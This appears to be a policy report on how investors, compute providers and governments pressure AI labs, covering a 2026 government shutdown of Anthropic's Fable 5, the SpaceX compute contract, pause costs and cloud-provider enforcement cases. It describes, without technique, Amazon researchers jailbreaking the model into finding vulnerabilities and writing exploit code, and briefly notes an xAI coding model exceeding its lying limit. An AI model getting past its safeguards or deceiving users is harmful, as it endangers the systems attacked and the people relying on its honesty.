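Within two days, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so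 that day and added that other labs' models worried him as well.

At 1 p.m. on Friday, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90 minutes after the formal order, but Herrera and Nolan's account agrees with Axios. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

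The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut down both models for everyone.

### What the government had heard, and from whom

Accounts differ on whether Amazon volunteered its finding. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon hinted at the same thing in a public statement, saying that governments often "seek our counsel" on security risks. But Herrera and Nolan's sources, who were also familiar with Amazon, said Jassy raised the finding himself. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked for general feedback earlier. Amazon has a reason to prefer Politico's version, because an investor looks less disloyal answering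 the government's question than volunteering the information.

Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon also called, while GeekWire interprets the same reporting as at least five including Amazon. None of these accounts includes what the other companies reported. They may have found flaws themselves or only heard about Amazon's.

The administration also had older grievances. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut that company off without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked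 to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. But the order came a day after Jassy's call, and Anthropic says Amazon's report preceded it. The report most likely gave officials who already distrusted Anthropic a reason to act immediately.

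### How serious the flaw was

Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Freifeld of Reuters reported that Lutnick warned in the letter of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Lutnick gave no details of the flaw.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It later tested this and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that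 made Mythos dangerous.

The outside experts who commented mostly agreed. Anthropic had privately shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise, said the information Fable 5 had given was "still a long way from dangerous". More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. The letter is weaker evidence about the flaw, because Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that her colleagues had not yet read the report.

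The flaw was therefore probably not very dangerous, but the safeguards still failed. Anthropic described the behavior as a borderline case that its classifiers should have blocked out of caution. But its detailed rules, published in July, listed writing exploits among the "high-risk" activities that Fable 5 should refuse. By that standard, the exploit code was more than a borderline case, even if weaker models could have written it.

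### Whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the model. "Dario refused," he wrote, according to the Miami Herald. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was "we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the model withdrawn. Sources close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, and said the 90-minute demand came without earlier warning or details of the threat.

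Anthropic declined to take the models down voluntarily, but it is less clear that it refused to fix them. A new classifier took about two weeks, so within the 90-minute deadline the company could only withdraw the models or argue. Withdrawing them for a few days would have been a sensible precaution if the flaw was serious, and Amazon had already told Anthropic what it had found. But Anthropic had evidence that the flaw was minor, and it says the government offered only a verbal description in reply. On the public evidence, it was reasonable to ask for a fix, but the deadline was unreasonable.

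The two sides also disagree about whether the government had cleared the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials had not objected. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a 2 June executive order that called for voluntary government reviews before release. The Decoder points out that the review process did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out.

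### Amazon's reasons to speak or stay silent

Amazon was more than an investor in Anthropic, and its roles gave it conflicting interests. The table lists what each role could have given Amazon reason to do, but it isn't evidence of what Jassy was thinking.

| Amazon's role | Reason to report the flaw | Reason to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | A major attack using Fable 5 could destroy much of its stake's value | A dispute with the government could lower that value and delay Anthropic's listing |
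| Cloud host | Attackers might use the model against Amazon's data centers and customers | A lab that loses sales may rent less computing power later |
| Reseller | Customers might blame Amazon for a dangerous product | Amazon loses its fees on Fable 5 |
| Competitor | A withdrawal removes a strong rival to Amazon's own models | The government might treat Amazon's models the same way |
| Government contractor | Officials value the warning, and would resent learning that Amazon had hidden the flaw | Little, unless agencies wanted to keep using the models |

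As an investor, Amazon had a lot to lose. Its second-quarter results included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its Anthropic holdings, according to Fortune (2026). If Amazon had been concerned only about its investment, it would probably have left the matter with Anthropic. An earlier Fortune article (2026) offers the charitable explanation that Amazon's staff were genuinely alarmed. That fits with Amazon telling Anthropic first and Jassy warning about other labs' models too, although both details come from Amazon's side.

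There is no direct evidence that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor. It is also unclear whether Jassy expected export controls, but he almost certainly knew how bad relations between Anthropic and the administration were. Amazon then stayed out of the negotiations. Some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched".

### A warning from Amazon, an order from the government

Amazon exerted influence by finding the flaw and passing the information on. It did not need to be a shareholder to do this, since Fable 5 was on public sale and other researchers could have tested it, but few of them could have reached the Treasury secretary the same day. Amazon could have stopped selling Fable 5 through its own cloud, but there are no reports that it did so or threatened to, and customers could still have bought the model elsewhere.

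Only the government could compel Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick used. A 2018 law allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the department's regulations allow it to inform a company that particular exports need a license. Kessler said that letters of this kind, unlike ordinary license applications, do not require sign-off from other departments.

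Lawyers doubted that these powers covered Fable 5. Customers use the model remotely, without receiving a copy. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether an AI company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied with the letter anyway and negotiated.

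### Terms of the return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. He wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

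By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic says the center found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate when it imposed export controls. The new classifier interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Moussouris complained afterwards of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hindered defenders.

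Anthropic also published four commitments:

- It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.
- It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and tell the government about them.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
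- It would work with the government and other labs toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic said these commitments partly reflected work it was already doing. It published no penalty for breaking them, and it isn't clear which ones the government had demanded. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

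To avoid another argument about what counts as serious, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The early draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times worse than the one below. Assessors score four things and add up the results:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have
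- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort they need to turn it into a working attack
- how easily they can learn the technique

Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one but not lower it. If the first score is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. The rating depends on when they assess the jailbreak. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been severe, but one that revealed it today would score zero because every scanner can detect it.

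Going by Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would also have scored zero, because every model tested could do the same. That score may be right, but Anthropic helped write the rule after the dispute, and the draft does not bind the government.

### Whether this was enforcement

The episode is better described as a security report followed by a government order than as enforcement of a safety commitment. Anthropic had promised strong safeguards for Fable 5, while saying openly that some jailbreaks would succeed. Amazon's finding did not show that Anthropic had broken this promise. No one had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be before a lab should withdraw a model. Amazon did not invoke any contract term against Anthropic. Lutnick's legal powers did not depend on any promise, so he could have sent the same letter to a lab that had made none.

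Amazon's warning still changed Anthropic's behavior, as enforcement might have. Anthropic fixed a weakness it considered minor, and accepted that the fix would frustrate users more. This fits poorly with Hermle and Leicht's expectation that funders will resist costly safety measures, because a funder's complaint led to one. It would fit even less well if Amazon had known what the consequences of its complaint would be.

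A future dispute could come closer to enforcement, because officials could test a model before release and compare a jailbreak with a published severity scale. But the proposal does not say what severity level would require Anthropic to withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, the only commitment is to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately. To require more than that, the government would have to use its own powers. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools" at its disposal if they skip the voluntary review.

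The order may also make flaws harder to find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage labs from being open with the government. Labs that saw an investor's report lead to a worldwide shutdown might also show their own investors less before a release, when flaws are easiest to fix.

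## SpaceX's compute contract with Anthropic and the cost of a pause

Five weeks before Amazon's warning, Elon Musk publicly claimed that he could cut off Anthropic's computing power if its AI caused harm. Amazon did not threaten to do this over Fable 5. Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, had begun renting computers to Anthropic, and it also competes with Anthropic by developing its own AI models, called Grok. The contract gives Musk some power over Anthropic, and it commits Anthropic to a fixed bill that it would owe even if it stopped training models for safety reasons.

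### A contract that kept growing

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, but did not publish the price. SpaceX disclosed it two weeks later, when it filed to list its shares. Under the terms quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over the full term, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

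The companies then enlarged the deal. By September the most that Anthropic could spend was $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. By late October it was $120.5 billion. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what each company had filed:

| Term | SpaceX's final prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
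|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Total | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Earliest notice by either side | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April 2027 and the end of May 2027 |

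Under the June terms, SpaceX could have taken back all its computers by November. The October terms guarantee Anthropic the computers through the winter but also require it to pay for them. Anthropic can still avoid paying most of the $120.5 billion. If it gave notice at the first opportunity, it would owe about $12 billion for December through March, plus the second agreement's fees for April and May.

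### Musk's claim about harm

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Musk wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was satisfied that Claude was good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of the filed terms lists no such right. Both companies describe the fee, the term and the 90 days' notice. A harm clause could still exist, because SpaceX has not published the contracts themselves. On 29 May, the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. The company replied that it did not have to, partly because it could end the agreements on notice and "easily" find other customers for the machines.

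Either company can use the termination right without giving a reason, but only from January 2027 and with 90 days' notice. The right Musk claimed would belong to SpaceX alone and would apply only in cases of harm to humanity. He did not define harm, mention a notice period, or say who would settle a disagreement. Simon Willison, a software developer, presumed that Musk would decide for himself.

Musk's statement gives SpaceX little legal power unless the unpublished contracts contain a harm clause. If SpaceX took the machines back before it could give notice of termination, it would probably be breaking the contract. Once it can give notice, it can leave without showing that Claude harmed anyone. The statement could still affect Anthropic's behavior, because Anthropic knows that Musk might use an ordinary termination right because of harm he attributes to Claude.

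One event has partly tested what Musk would count as harm. In June the Commerce secretary called the risk from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "unacceptable" and forced Anthropic to withdraw both. SpaceX kept renting computers to Anthropic and agreed to supply many more over the following months.

### Whether SpaceX could afford to leave

An unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.0 billion of $14.6 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic. SpaceX's whole AI business brought in $7.6 billion, just over half of the company's revenue. According to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026), that figure includes sales from Grok and from Cursor, a coding-software company SpaceX acquired. Computer rentals alone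 may therefore account for less than half of revenue.

SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic will grow. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, about half of SpaceX's total revenue if its other revenue stayed the same. SpaceX's AI business made its first profit in the third quarter, and losing Anthropic without a replacement would probably eliminate that profit.

However, SpaceX might not find it hard to replace Anthropic. While computing power is scarce, SpaceX can rent the machines to someone else, as it told the regulator, or use them to train Grok. Musk has said he had training Grok in mind when he asked for a short contract. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes him as writing in May that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he later said the companies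 might renew the deal at a higher or lower price, or let it end.

His threat is therefore most credible when computing power is scarce, which is also when Anthropic would have the most trouble replacing SpaceX's capacity. Spring 2027 could be such a time. The chip maker AMD is due to supply Anthropic with its first gigawatt of capacity in the first half of 2027, and the data center company TeraWulf will not start delivering until late in the year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power, about half of its total compute bill. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but the sum nearly matches SpaceX's revenue from Customer B. If SpaceX was the supplier, its departure would remove a large part of Anthropic's capacity, though less than half, because short-term machines cost significantly more than those Anthropic rents for years.

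If SpaceX did leave and blamed harm from Claude, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason. SpaceX would gain most from taking the machines back when Claude was beating Grok, whether or not Claude had become more dangerous. Musk's AI business also has a poor record of keeping its own commitments. In 2025 it released a coding model that exceeded the limit on lying it had published a week earlier. There is no evidence that Musk plans to use the contract this way, but a safety commitment needs a more impartial enforcer than a competitor who sets the standard alone.

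### What Anthropic has promised to spend

SpaceX is one of many suppliers, and reports of what Anthropic has committed to spend range from about $390 billion to $895 billion. Most of these reports count different things. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, starts with the largest cloud contracts and adds others. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, groups the commitments by when the capacity becomes available. Both used the October filing, while Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, used a revised version from 2 November.

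| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Those contracts plus deals with two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda |
| $518 billion | IT之家 | Minimum spending on AI infrastructure over ten years, as known in September |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
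| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts plus deals to lease chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rounded total from the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Cape Fear Advisors | Commitments of every kind in the November filing |

The last figure is the most complete, but Anthropic may never have to pay all of it. About $213.8 billion of it is for arrangements that a party can already terminate, or that depend on conditions such as a supplier raising the money to build a data center.

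How soon Anthropic has to pay matters more for a pause than the total. It expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, an average of $17.5 billion a quarter. That is slightly more than its revenue in the third quarter.

### The cost of three months

Suppose Anthropic stops training models and serving customers for three months after SpaceX has delivered all the promised capacity. At $3.1 billion a month, it would owe SpaceX $9.3 billion, about 55% of its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. This assumes that SpaceX gives no discount and that Anthropic cannot rent the machines to anyone else. Canceling would not help with such a short pause, because the notice period is also about three months.

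Anthropic would owe the fixed $9.3 billion fee whether or not it paused, so a pause would neither increase the fee nor save Anthropic any of it.

The result changes a great deal if Anthropic stops training but keeps running its finished models. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, the SpaceX machines were meant mainly to run those models for Claude subscribers. They could keep doing so. The table is based on an illustrative assumption that Anthropic uses a fifth of the machines for training.

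| What Anthropic does for three months | SpaceX's fees for idle machines | Share of third-quarter revenue | Immediate effect on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops training and serving customers | $9.3 billion | 55% | Loses nearly all of them |
| Stops training and leaves those machines idle | $1.9 billion | 11% | None |
| Stops training and uses those machines to serve customers | None | 0% | They could rise, if customers want more |

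Anthropic's old promise was to pause development, so the training-only cases are closer to what it would have required. A full stop would make sense only if the models already on sale were also dangerous.

Most of Anthropic's training probably happens on other suppliers' machines. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. These figures are hard to reconcile with the $5.6 billion that Forlini gives for all computing in the second quarter. If both are right, Anthropic spent $6.5 billion in the first quarter and less in the second, while its sales more than doubled. But if research takes close to four-fifths of the computing, as in Kahn's figures, a training pause would free far more machines than customers could use at once.

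Anthropic has software that can move work between different companies' chips. During a long pause, it could serve customers on the machines it had been using for training, give SpaceX 90 days' notice and eventually save up to $3.1 billion a month. The same notice clause that exposes Anthropic to Musk would make a pause cheaper. Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts with Amazon and Google offer no such saving.

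Anthropic could afford a short pause. It had $131 billion in October and raised $117.6 billion at its listing, a total of about $249 billion, and three months of SpaceX's fees would use less than 4% of that. The greater danger is that competitors would release better models during the pause. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz thinks one reason was that its models compared less well with competitors' for a time. If he is right, customers reacted to a much smaller disadvantage than a pause would create.

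### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made its promise to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It removed the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes what replaced it:

- a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding
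- regular reports on risk, with review by outside experts in certain cases
- "industry-wide recommendations", which are safeguards that Anthropic thinks would keep risk low if every lab adopted them

Anthropic will grade itself against the roadmap. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the company replaced the only provision that could have stopped a release with one that merely documents it. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it no longer promises to. If it misses a safeguard, an employee or a journalist can now show only that it missed a goal, whereas under the old policy they could say that it had promised to stop.

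Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others sped up, and presented the change as a renewed commitment to safety. His argument is strongest when the danger comes from the whole industry's progress, since a competitor would soon build a similar model anyway. It is weaker when one lab's own model is unsafe, because withholding that model prevents the harm it would have caused.

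Holden Karnofsky instead stressed that the promise had pressured Anthropic to find that its models were not dangerous. A company that must stop if a test goes badly has a reason to design an easy test or interpret the result generously. A softer promise might therefore lead to more honest testing. But the pressure came from the consequences of stopping, which include lost sales and disappointed investors. Karnofsky blamed competitors, but his explanation is consistent with funders having had an indirect influence.

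There is no public evidence that an investor or a compute provider asked for the change. The strongest circumstantial evidence is that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation the same month, and investors paying that price would presumably prefer a company that had not promised to stop. But the timing proves little, because someone could just as easily use it to blame the Pentagon. On the day Anthropic published the new policy, Pete Hegseth gave it an ultimatum over its limits on military use, and two days later Anthropic refused to drop those limits.

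The SpaceX contract cannot have caused the change either, because the companies signed it in May. The change may instead have made the contract easier to sign, since Anthropic might have hesitated to take on such large fixed contracts while still promising to stop training under certain conditions. But it already had large fixed bills in February, having committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

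The lack of evidence that funders had influence is only weak evidence that they had none. Much of what is known about Microsoft's pressure on OpenAI comes from private messages made public through Musk's lawsuit, and no court has forced the release of Anthropic's negotiations with its investors. Amazon and Google also held only non-voting stock, so Anthropic's leaders could have resisted a direct request from either. Any influence more likely came through what Anthropic's leaders expected funders to accept, which might leave no written record.

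### Slowing down together

In a June 2026 report, Anthropic favored a mechanism through which the leading labs could slow or pause training together, to give safety research time to catch up. According to Fudan University, the report concluded that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less. *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this reasoning "fundamentally wrong" and argues that Anthropic ignored many of the other effects that stopping alone could have. For instance, a leading lab that gave up sales would show governments that it believed its own warnings.

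In September Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps, but Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that Anthropic committed itself only to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two were requests to the whole industry.

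Anthropic kept to that position when it described its plans to investors. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that, apart from the evaluators, the company will not slow down on its own. He takes its main business plan to be using AI to speed up AI research, and notes its warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who bought shares on that basis could reasonably object to a unilateral slowdown, although the founders had said they might move more slowly for safety. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

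A legal limit on every lab would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of a pause, since customers would have no faster-moving American rival to switch to, though Anthropic would still have to pay its fixed bills. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a shared limit, but that doesn't make its argument for one wrong.

Anthropic's compute providers might tolerate one lab's pause, but they have a strong financial reason to oppose the industry-wide slowdown that Anthropic says it wants. If Anthropic alone stopped training, SpaceX or Amazon could find another lab to rent any machines Anthropic gave up. If every lab stopped, those machines would be much harder to rent out, and orders for new data centers and chips would probably fall.

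## When cloud companies and chip makers restrict customers

No compute provider is known to have cut off an AI lab for breaking a safety commitment. But cloud companies have restricted other customers, and in 2025 Microsoft held back one lab's model while testing it. These cases are the best available guide to what a provider might do to a lab.

### Parler, an Israeli military unit and Grok 4

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said it had raised concerns in November 2020 about threats of violence on the site, NDTV reported. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Parler had a backlog of about 26,000 posts that it acknowledged "potentially encouraged violence", according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog. AWS wrote to Parler on 9 January,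 citing 98 posts that encouraged violence. *Parler sues Amazon over removal from servers after Capitol riot* (Dolmetsch and Day, 2021) reports that AWS took the site offline early on 11 January, after Apple and Google had removed Parler's app from their stores.

Parler sued the same day, arguing that its contract required 30 days' notice of termination. But the contract also let AWS suspend a customer immediately for a breach, and Parler did not dispute that some posts had broken AWS's acceptable-use policy, according to Techdirt's *Judge Easily Rejects Parler's Demands To Have Amazon Reinstate Parler*. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler had claimed that the suspension would mean its "extinction", but it found another host. Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle* that it was then running a bare-bones site on a Russian-owned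 service.

Microsoft acted more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. The Associated Press had already investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure, and Microsoft employees had protested against that use, according to The New Arab. Microsoft began a review on 15 August. In late September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, because its standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

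Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers used Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, and did not look at the unit's stored data. This material supported parts of the Guardian's story. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promises to customers.

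The unit had probably moved the surveillance recordings before Microsoft cut off its access. According to a Guardian extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have taken them out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the Guardian's earlier article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to AWS. Enforcing Microsoft's rule may therefore have done little to reduce the surveillance.

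In July 2025, the AI lab xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced antisemitic messages sympathetic to Nazism while Microsoft was preparing to sell the new Grok 4 model through Azure AI Foundry. The Verge reported in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* that Microsoft spent July attacking the model to find its weaknesses, and that a source called some early results "very ugly". Microsoft then offered Grok 4 to only a handful of customers. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, contrasts this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which Microsoft's chief executive had hurried onto the same service earlier that year.

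Microsoft later opened Grok 4 to all Azure customers, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* described a month of work with xAI on the model's design, a set of safety tests, and a content filter that was on by default. It did not name a rule that the earlier version had broken. Microsoft did not need one, because as a reseller it could decide when to start selling the model.

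| | Parler | Israeli military unit | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule invoked | AWS's acceptable-use policy | Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | None made public |
| What prompted action | Violent posts and the Capitol riot | Press reports, alongside staff protests | Antisemitic output and poor test results |
| What the provider restricted | All hosting | Some storage and AI services | Sales to most Azure customers |
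| Speed | Two days after the final notice | About seven weeks after the Guardian's report | Microsoft held the model back from the start |
| Another supplier | Yes, after a period with a very limited site | Reportedly planned to use AWS | Not needed, since xAI had its own data center |

Amazon and Microsoft dropped customers only after the customers' conduct had become a public scandal. AWS makes its case against a customer from public material such as screenshots, according to TechCentral, and Microsoft learned where to look from a newspaper. A lab that skips a promised safety test may leave no public trace, so its cloud host might never find out. Microsoft could judge Grok 4 for itself because it planned to sell the model and could test it first. Amazon's researchers likewise found the flaw in Claude Fable 5 by testing the model, without needing to look inside Anthropic's account.

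Providers also choose which customers to discipline. According to Goldman's blog, AT&T once had a secret contract that let a spammer break its rules, and it dropped the spammer when the contract became public. AWS would find it much harder to drop a lab that has promised it more than $100 billion than it did to drop Parler.

### What the published terms require

The large cloud companies publish standard terms. Labs negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret and may differ, but the standard terms show what providers usually ask for.

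The AWS acceptable-use policy (2021) lists six bans, including bans on fraud, incitement to violence, spam and attacks on computer systems. When AWS decides whether a customer has broken the policy, it may consider what the customer does to prevent violations. Google (2025) similarly bans illegal activity and violations of other people's legal rights.

AWS has a separate policy for AI, but it covers only the AI services that AWS provides, including other companies' models, so it probably doesn't apply to a lab that rents ordinary servers to train its own model. AWS (2025) requires customers to evaluate risks and add human oversight when they use AI for consequential decisions, and to give AWS information about their compliance when it asks. It also forbids using these services to "perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control". This is close to one of the limits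 that Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon in 2026, so Amazon's standard terms would have supported Anthropic's position on weapons.

Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services requires more testing. Customers must test their applications "thoroughly, continuously" and ensure that people can monitor and interrupt systems that act on their own. The code lets customers produce otherwise forbidden content to evaluate a safety system, so its content restrictions do not stop a lab from running such tests. These requirements cover applications built with Microsoft's AI services, so they too would not apply to a lab that only rents computing power.

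Neither AWS's nor Microsoft's published terms require a lab to follow its own safety framework. But AWS (2026) requires customers to obey all laws that apply to their use of its services, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. AWS could therefore argue that a lab that ignored its framework had also broken its cloud contract. The lab would reply that SB 53 governs how it develops models and has little to do with how it uses AWS. No court is known to have considered this argument.

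AWS's standard agreement already gives it enough power to punish a lab, whether to enforce a safety commitment or to help a government make the lab abandon one. AWS can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's activity is a security risk to anyone, and it can end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. It can also end the agreement immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", even if no law requires it to. If Anthropic's contract had contained that clause during the Pentagon dispute, a request from Pete Hegseth might have been enough to let Amazon drop the company.

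### What a safety clause would need

A cloud company that wanted to hold a lab to its framework would need a more specific clause. Suppose a contract had repeated xAI's 2025 promise about how often its models could lie, which its own coding model soon exceeded. The contract would have had to settle four things:

- The trigger must be measurable. xAI's limit was a percentage on a named test, but the company exempted coding models, so the clause would also have to list the models it covered.
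- The provider needs evidence. Since it cannot tell from outside whether a lab ran a test, as Heim and colleagues found, the lab would have to share its results or let an outside auditor repeat the test.
- Someone independent must decide disputes. Microsoft's code of conduct leaves violations to its "sole discretion", but Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop models that compete with those of their lab customers.
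- The remedy should start small. The provider could set a deadline for a fix, then refuse extra capacity, then stop selling the model. Suspending the whole account would also disconnect people who use the lab's older and safer models, so it should come last.

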